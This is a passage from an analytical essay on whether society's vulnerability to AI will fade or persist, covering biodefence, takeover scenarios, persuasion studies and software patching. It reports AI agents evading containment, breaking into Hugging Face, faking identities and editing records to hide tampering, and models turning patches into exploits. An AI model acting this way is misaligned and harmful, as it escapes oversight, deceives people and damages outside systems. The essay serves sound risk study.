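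Buterin begins with measures that work against a pathogen before anyone has identified it. He estimates that better filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that immediately told people they were infected, so they could isolate, could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20.

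He concludes that even measles could no longer spread. Measles has an R0 of 15, so a factor of 18 would cut the average number of new infections per case to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out. At the lower end of his range, the number falls only to 1.5, and measles would still spread. Smallpox, with an R0 of 4.9, would die out either way. The factors may also overlap, because filters at work do little to reduce spread from a sick person who stays at home.

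These measures could protect people who have never been exposed to a disease, as quarantine protected American Samoa in 1918, and without closing ports. But they have to be in place in a very large number of buildings before the disease arrives. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that concludes that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Vaccines are the more direct parallel, and they are now developed much faster. Indigenous Americans waited about 286 years for a safe vaccine against smallpox. The mumps vaccine took about four years in the 1960s, which was the record until COVID-19. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December.

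In 2021 the G7 leaders backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. One modelling study estimated that meeting this goal for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8 million deaths by the end of 2021. AI might help meet the 100-day goal by speeding up vaccine design.

Vaccine developers could move quickly in 2020 because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the messenger RNA method that the first vaccine used. HIV still has no licensed vaccine, more than 40 years after scientists identified the virus. An attacker could choose a similarly difficult pathogen, or release several at once. Supporters of the mission reply that researchers can prepare prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. That would help against relatives of known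 viruses, but less against a pathogen designed to evade those vaccines.

COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly, but their distribution was slow and unequal. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Developing a vaccine no longer takes centuries, but people without money or influence can still wait much longer than others to get it.

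### Institutions that rely on AI

Over-reliance on AI is harder to correct because it can develop without anyone intending harm. In a scenario Bernardi and colleagues describe, companies, ministries and armies hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better at making them. The results become hard for people to check, and institutions then use other AI systems as auditors.

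They suggest keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. A government could also require human approval for some decisions, protect staff who report problems, and remove a harmful AI decision-maker, as competition authorities act against harmful business decisions.

But people who depend on a system have reasons to keep it even after they begin to distrust it. A human who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may not be checking any of them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) argues for acting early, while companies and their customers are still deciding how to use AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on a person's behalf). A company that sells agents can make human approval the default, provide tools that detect failures, and discourage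 their use in critical services.

Simons and colleagues also raise the objection that the language of resilience can suggest that AI will arrive whatever anyone does and that people must adjust to it. Their answer is to assess companies as well as countries, since a company that spreads agents widely increases the exposure that others must cope with. This would make companies more accountable, but only if they publish accurate information or someone can compel them to.

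### When the attacker is the most capable AI

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is the most direct attempt to extend the argument to AI takeover. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI that controls much of the world releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

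He argues only that an attack would have a good chance of partly failing, which could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. He also names three conditions: local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI, that AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

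Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. In the AI 2027 scenario, the most capable systems are all misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and they use their lead to prevent rivals. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, added that all the defensive technology would then come from AI systems whose goals the takeover would serve. Those systems could simply not build whatever would stop it, or build a poor version.

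Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, suggested that employees ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that employees who trusted the AI would never agree that an omission proved bad intent. He conceded that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position.

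Kokotajlo also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought a six-month lead would matter little if an attacker needed years to build the factories and machines for a takeover. But both agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than Kokotajlo's scenario, that slower progress would leave more room for defence, and that building a single dominant AI was a dangerous plan.

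The Hudson's Bay Company's vaccinations among the Cree in 1837–38, which neither man mentions, offer a parallel to Buterin's first condition. The company could protect the Cree because it did not answer to the American officials who had excluded the Mandans from vaccination. People facing a misaligned AI would also need defences from a supplier the AI did not control. Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread widely partly for this reason, although he also favours slowing the most advanced systems.

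## The case that human vulnerability to AI would last or grow

People who think human vulnerability to AI would last or grow argue that a capable AI system, unlike a virus, could plan. Smallpox never evolved to evade the immunity that cowpox gave, and vaccination of the kind Jenner introduced in 1798 still protected people in the 1970s. An AI system could examine a defence, work out why its attack had failed, and try something else. They also argue that human abilities improve slowly, that societies will come to depend on AI, and that people would not recover from a bad enough defeat.

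### An opponent that studies the defence

A capable AI might resemble the colonizers more than the diseases they carried, because it could plan. Influenza mutates so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, but its mutations arise by chance and are not directed at a particular vaccine. The colonizers could plan how to overcome resistance, as when France recruited African soldiers who resisted malaria and Chile brought modern rifles against the Mapuche. Their advantage did not fade as people gained immunity.

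An imperfect defence is also much weaker against an opponent that can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of malicious changes to a program. One attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20), and with 100 it is over 99 percent. An attacker that learned from each refusal would do better still. But defenders learn from failed attempts too. A reviewer who catches one malicious change may block the sender and warn others, so the attempts are not fully independent. How much an attacker gains by repeated attempts therefore depends largely on which side learns more from each failure.

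In July 2026, AI agents in two separate sets of tests changed their approach when something blocked them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first case. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately and without the internet found that they could use a shared server to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. In early July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team blocked one route, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the server. The rebuild erased the agents' message board, which the people leading the response did not know existed. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board.

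The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents began looking for solutions elsewhere, and over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most already had the answer that the test required. They had read online that the scoring would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

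Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and investigators made the connection the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier warning signs or failed to act on them. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May.

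Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It also began to isolate its test environments more strictly, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, part of the weakness was easy to correct, because the company had a defence and had not used it in its own tests. However, OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and their developers may not use such safeguards.

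### The British AI Security Institute's tests

The second case comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

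In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. One agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

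AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise itself. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, tightening internet access and checking that its tasks are solvable. It calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases, because alert people stopped the agents where no technical barrier would have.

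The exercise's design encouraged some of this behavior. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. Its results are good evidence that current systems can respond to an obstacle by deceiving people, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

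### People against AI in contests of persuasion

People can learn too, but each has to learn separately, while a developer can improve an AI system once and copy the improvement everywhere. Researchers have measured how much practice helps in persuasion, for example.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further opinion moved than after a non-political chat.

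| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 12.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, an increase that could be due to chance. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

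Limiting the AI to the length and speed of human replies worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came largely from the number of checkable claims it could make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation, judging by the increase the paper reports, yet did as well as the slowed AI.

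Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and they were about as likely to think a partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. Coaching debaters would not fix this, because it is the audience that fails to spot the falsehoods. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, so education may help a little.

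In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This limits the harm that one conversation can do, but it doesn't mean that people became harder to persuade. Someone who has returned to an old opinion may be just as open to the next conversation, and a conversation shortly before an election or a boardroom vote could affect the result before its effect fades. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

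The experiments also favoured the AI in some ways. The participants were paid for their attention, the conversations were in writing, and the persuaders were strangers. A trusted friend or doctor might do better, and most people will not spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from an unknown sender. The coaching result matters most for how long human vulnerability would last. Eight hours of training barely helped some of the world's best debaters, while a limit on the AI closed the gap at once. That protection lasts only as long as somebody can enforce the limit. The vulnerability could matter beyond elections, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI might use persuasion on the people who audit it.

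### How dependence could increase exposure

The Spanish Crown paid for vaccination partly because it needed Indigenous taxpayers and workers. American officials left the Mandans, from whom they expected little, out of their vaccination program. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, though it does not mention these cases. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well because they need people to function. If AI did most of the work, they would have less reason to do so, and people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it.

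Wages make up about 60 percent of American economic output, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike, consumers can buy elsewhere, and governments need taxes from both. A general strike would be a disaster for any government if people did 60 percent of all work, but if they did 5 percent, the government could wait for it to end. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will obey, while an automated force could not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

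Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push societies in this direction. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind one that does not. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so human skills could decline before AI has fully replaced workers. Human vulnerability would therefore grow even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

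Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on them. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers need few taxes from their citizens and often give them little say. The AI companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", and say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to prevent it.

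*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which many small disruptions weaken a society until a single event causes a catastrophe. Hunger and displacement similarly left colonized peoples less able to survive the next epidemic. On this view, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their needs.

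The incentives in the argument from dependence are real, but it is less clear that they would prevail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. People also still have votes and do most of the work, so they could set limits before their bargaining power declined. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because mass unemployment might reduce the demand that pays for new AI systems, or lead voters to elect governments that want to stop them.

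### The state of vulnerability

Dependence might also make a sudden failure more dangerous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access to escape human control if something went wrong. People could create this state by connecting a system to a power grid or an army because it was useful there. An AI system could also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant to give it.

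The trigger for a loss of control could then be misalignment, or an ordinary malfunction in a system whose goals are sound. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could rule out every malfunction over a system's whole working life, and they think most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to some loss of control. They therefore recommend staying out of that state for as long as possible. If society enters it anyway, people would have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on access and emergency plans, whereas a person who has survived smallpox no longer has to guard against it.

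The claim that a loss of control would come eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance in any year is p and stays the same, then over n years

chance of at least one loss of control = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and defenders reduce it by a tenth every year, the total never exceeds about 10 percent. Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect the risk to rise instead, as more capable systems take on more important jobs. They do not estimate probabilities, though, and their conclusion that disaster is likely rests partly on the advice to assume the worst when nobody can prove a system safe.

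They also distinguish bounded from strict loss of control. In a bounded loss, people suffer great damage but can still contain the system, perhaps at enormous cost. A strict loss is permanent and so severe that it could mean human extinction. A society could recover from a bounded loss, learn from it and improve its defences, but it could not do so after a strict one.

### Outcomes that leave no chance to recover

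Even severe epidemics usually left immune survivors. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. If it took control and left people alive, they might understand exactly what had happened but be unable to reverse it, much as colonized peoples recovered their numbers after they had lost their land.

Some colonized peoples died out, but others elsewhere were still alive and could learn of the danger. A worldwide catastrophe would leave no such outsiders.

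Small failures might give people some of the protection without the catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and both OpenAI and AISI began changing their practices within weeks. Variolation worked in a similar way, but the mild infection and the severe one came from the same virus. An incident in 2026 can prepare people for later AI systems only if those systems fail in recognizable ways. A more capable system might hide its intentions until it could succeed, in which case the first failure people saw would be the decisive one.

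This argument applies even if the vulnerability is brief. If a takeover came in eight years, it would not help the people affected that defences would have been good enough in ten. The argument does require a system capable of a takeover to exist before those defences do, and we cannot judge how likely that is from the possibility of an irreversible outcome.

### Replies to the case for lasting vulnerability

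One reply is that people found and stopped the agents in both incidents, and that such behaviour is rare. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real organizations, or about one in 47,000 runs. An error in the test setup had given the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. The oldest model recognized that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 also suspected this but convinced itself otherwise. The newest worked out that its target was real and stopped, which is a hopeful sign, though it is only one case and the model stopped later than Anthropic would have liked.

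AISI's rate was far higher, at 10 runs in 122, so the figure depends heavily on the test. Both totals leave out anything the reviewers failed to recognize. Outside checks on the Hugging Face incident were limited too. Fortune (2026) reports that two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although the message board had first appeared in May.

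Defenders can also use AI. AISI used automated scans of its records and expert review to look for similar behaviour in other runs. OpenAI used automated monitoring to find patterns in the agents' reasoning that its staff had overlooked, but it improved the monitor after learning what to look for. Defenders facing a new kind of attack would not have that knowledge. In politics, if rival campaigns had equally good AI persuaders, neither would gain much over the other. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that build the systems, because they could decide which positions the AI would argue for.

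Another reply is that many AI systems could keep one another in check. The Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a signal to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. The agents did not reliably check each other, but they were not well organized either. One company had also built them all, and they were working on the same test. Systems from competing developers might be quicker to report one another, though Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competitors face the same pressure to hand more decisions to AI.

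The best reply is that nothing in this evidence shows an AI system that could take over a country. The agents were trying to pass tests. An earlier Fortune (2026) article quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack the institute's other systems.

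Those who fear a takeover can answer that it need not begin with an ambition to rule. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Gathering resources is an early step in many takeover scenarios. But to control a country, the agents would need money, machinery and the cooperation of a great many people as well as stolen passwords, and neither incident suggests that they could have obtained these.

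## What the disagreement about AI turns on

People who expect humans to adapt to AI and people who expect the vulnerability to last often accept the same evidence. They disagree mainly about how fast protection spreads, whether the danger adapts to it, whether people learn enough from early failures, who gets protection first, and whether people could recover from a serious loss. By far the best data on these questions come from software security, but persuasion, engineered pathogens and over-reliance on AI may work differently.

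### Whether protection spreads faster than new dangers appear

A simple model makes the question more precise. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a new danger appears every T months, and every h months people repair half of the exposure that remains. Each danger starts as one full unit of exposure, falls to a half after h months, to a quarter after 2h, and so on. Over its whole life it contributes h/ln 2 unit-months, or about 1.44h. Since one danger arrives every T months,

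average outstanding exposure = h/(T ln 2)

The unit is one danger that nobody has begun to repair.

| Time to repair half the exposure | New danger every 8 months | New danger every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 2.2 | 4.3 |

If a new danger appears every four months, a society that repairs half its exposure in a month carries, on average, the equivalent of about a third of one danger, while a society that takes a year to repair half carries more than four and never catches up. The average exposure depends only on the ratio of h, the time needed to repair half the exposure, to T, the time between new dangers. If AI made dangers appear twice as often and also made repairs twice as fast, the exposure would stay the same.

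The danger from smallpox barely changed over time, so even slow gains in protection could eventually remove most of it. If people had halved their exposure every 50 years, less than 2 percent of it would have remained after 300 years.

The model treats all dangers as equally serious and repaired at the same steady rate. It leaves out defences that work against several dangers at once, as cleaner air would against many pathogens, and the births that kept producing people without immunity to smallpox. It also measures exposure rather than damage, and a badly protected hospital that nobody attacks is exposed but unharmed. The biggest gap is that nobody knows what T is for AI.

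AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a rough idea of the pace of AI progress. It defines the length of a hacking task as the time a human expert would need, and measures the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. On software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months.

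T would be between four and five months if each doubling brought one new danger, but a doubling might bring none or several. AISI's measurements are also reaching their limit, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them. The trend does not depend on any single model, though. Leaving one out changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

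Repair times are easier to measure. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. CyberScoop reports that in the 2026 edition the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Many organizations also have a remedy and do not apply it, like the doctors who had quinine and stopped using it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. The study found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent.

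Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a shorter median of 9 days from detection to repair. He works for Qualys, a security company that supplied records for the Verizon study. The two medians probably differ because he counts each affected machine or program separately, while Verizon measures the time until a flaw is fully patched. More worryingly, 35 percent of cases were still open four weeks after the flaw joined the CISA list, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and 9 percent had no prospect of repair soon.

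That last 9 percent matters more than the median. Abbasi's figures roughly fit a half-life of half a month for the cases that organizations do repair. With three new dangers a year, those cases would add less than 0.2 to the average exposure. If nobody ever repaired the other 9 percent, they would add 0.27 every year and outweigh the repaired cases within a year. That growth would slow as old machines went out of use.

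The workload is also growing faster than organizations can handle it. In four years, the number of cases linked to the CISA list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Organizations fixed more than ever in 2025, yet the number still unfixed after four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million over the same four years. Abbasi concludes that human-run patching has reached its limit and that only automation can close the gap. Qualys would benefit if customers agreed, but the backlog is real whether or not he is right about automation. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar overload among people who receive reports of flaws. Some programmes that pay for such reports have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

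Attackers have meanwhile become faster. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers found that in 2018 the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. The average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, meaning that the first attack came before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them could pull this average down, so it does not show that most attacks come before a patch. But other measures have moved the same way. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the CISA list fell from 8.5 days to 5. Digital Today reports that attackers used two recent flaws about 20 and 10 hours after disclosure.

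Defenders have been losing ground, but AI explains little of this so far. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study began with a software flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes most successful break-ins of 2025 to ordinary human and organizational failures.

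AI could also speed up repairs. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organizations might use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. That would lower h, but perhaps by less than it seems, because writing a patch faster doesn't remove the delays in installing it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

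Defenders can also start before attackers have the same tools. How long this adaptation buffer lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 29 May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap is slightly wider than in October 2025.

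Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the general gap is almost twice what public tests show, because open models do worse on tests their developers cannot see.

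If the buffer lasts four months, an organization that repairs half its remaining exposure every 43 days would have about 14 percent left at the end. One that needs a year to repair half would still have 79 percent. Four months is therefore enough for most ordinary patches, but not for replacing old hospital equipment.

The backlog of known software flaws would be a good test of whether the vulnerability is temporary. The case that it is would be much stronger if, as defenders adopted AI, the total backlog shrank and the share of flaws still open after four weeks fell well below the 27 percent of 2024. If both kept rising despite better tools, software would no longer be the optimists' best example.

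### Whether the danger adapts to the defence

Publishing a software fix can make anyone who has not yet installed it easier to attack, because attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was. By contrast, vaccinating one village did not make smallpox more dangerous to the next.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on this delay, known as the patch gap. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, public information about fixes that Mozilla had made to its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks that could read any file on a computer as soon as its user opened a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

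A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attacks worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026 and took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The model rediscovered this flaw every time. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They failed to break into Google's Chrome browser, despite spending about $100,000.

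Closed models can do this too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built 8 working attacks from them. It built another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Each of the Windows attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, and Axios reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Anthropic notes that attackers used to be slowed down because few people had the skill to work backwards from a patch.

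These experiments show that a defence can supply the information for the next attack. They are weaker evidence that AI can keep finding new ways in after people close the old ones. All six Firefox attacks used the same way out of the sandbox, so closing it should have stopped them. Repeating the experiment on later releases would show whether the model could find another. The model's failure on Chrome suggests that strong defences can still stop such attacks, although Chrome is not safe from AI in general. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known Chrome flaws into an attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

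Human attackers adapt. Kutscher reports that as email filters improved, fraudulent emails fell to 6 percent of break-ins in 2025, while fraudulent phone calls rose to 11 percent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* includes the objection that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. In July 2026, some AI agents also adapted, without human direction, by finding new routes after staff had blocked the first.

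To settle the point, researchers would need a longer contest. They could let defenders change their methods repeatedly and measure how long each change kept an AI attacker out. If each new defence held for longer than the last, the attacker would be running out of options. If each held for less time, the danger from AI would be more like the danger from the colonizers than from their diseases. AISI cannot test this on its current simulated networks because nobody defends them, but it is adding active defences.

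### Whether early failures are survivable and instructive

An early failure helps people prepare only if they notice it, work out what went wrong, and later meet something similar. Even noticing is hard. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. One espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden in some networks for nearly 400 days, while organizations commonly keep their activity records for only 90. By the time those organizations found it, they had lost the record of how the attackers had entered, so they survived the attack but could learn very little from it. Organizations did get better at discovering break-ins themselves, finding 52 percent of them, compared with 43 percent a year earlier.

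Developers hope to learn from tests instead, where a failure should do no harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A reassuring result for one version of a model also may not hold even for the next version. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before.

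How long governments should wait before acting also depends on how much they can learn from failures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, while governments that wait for good evidence may leave people unprotected when the harm comes. Waiting makes sense if small failures come first and reveal what the large ones would look like. If they don't, governments would take on the risk of delay and learn little from it.

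The 2026 incidents were survivable, and the organizations involved changed their practices. Researchers could check whether those changes will help with later models. Before testing a new model, they could list the failures that earlier incidents led them to expect, then count how many of the model's failures were on the list. They could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the lists included most of the failures and behaviour in tests matched behaviour in use, that would be evidence that people can learn to manage AI from experience, at least for systems not much more capable than those studied.

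### Who gets protection first

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it only through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the participants were trusted cyber defenders and found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, an anonymous post, puts the number of partners at roughly 50.

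OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to use Daybreak to widen access and relax those limits.

The head start from Glasswing was short. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test of attacks against part of Chrome, and Mythos Preview in 56. Broader estimates give a longer lag, so the two models may be closer on this test than overall. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models. However, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing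 AI, also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. When CAISI assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, it had judged the best open model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed ones. An organization without access receives the new tools on the same day as attackers, and it may have fewer people who know how to use them.

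Limiting the model to Glasswing partners is only partly like Cass's order, which kept federal doctors away from the upper Missouri. Vaccinating a chosen group gave little direct protection to people far away, but when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits. A small hospital could gain from the programme without having access to the model.

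An organization would gain less from restricted access if it relied on specialized equipment that no partner had examined. If it updates slowly, the fixes could even make it less safe because of the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Thousands of new fixes would protect organizations that update quickly but give attackers more ways into those that don't. Restricted access could then make most software safer while widening the gap between well-run and badly run organizations.

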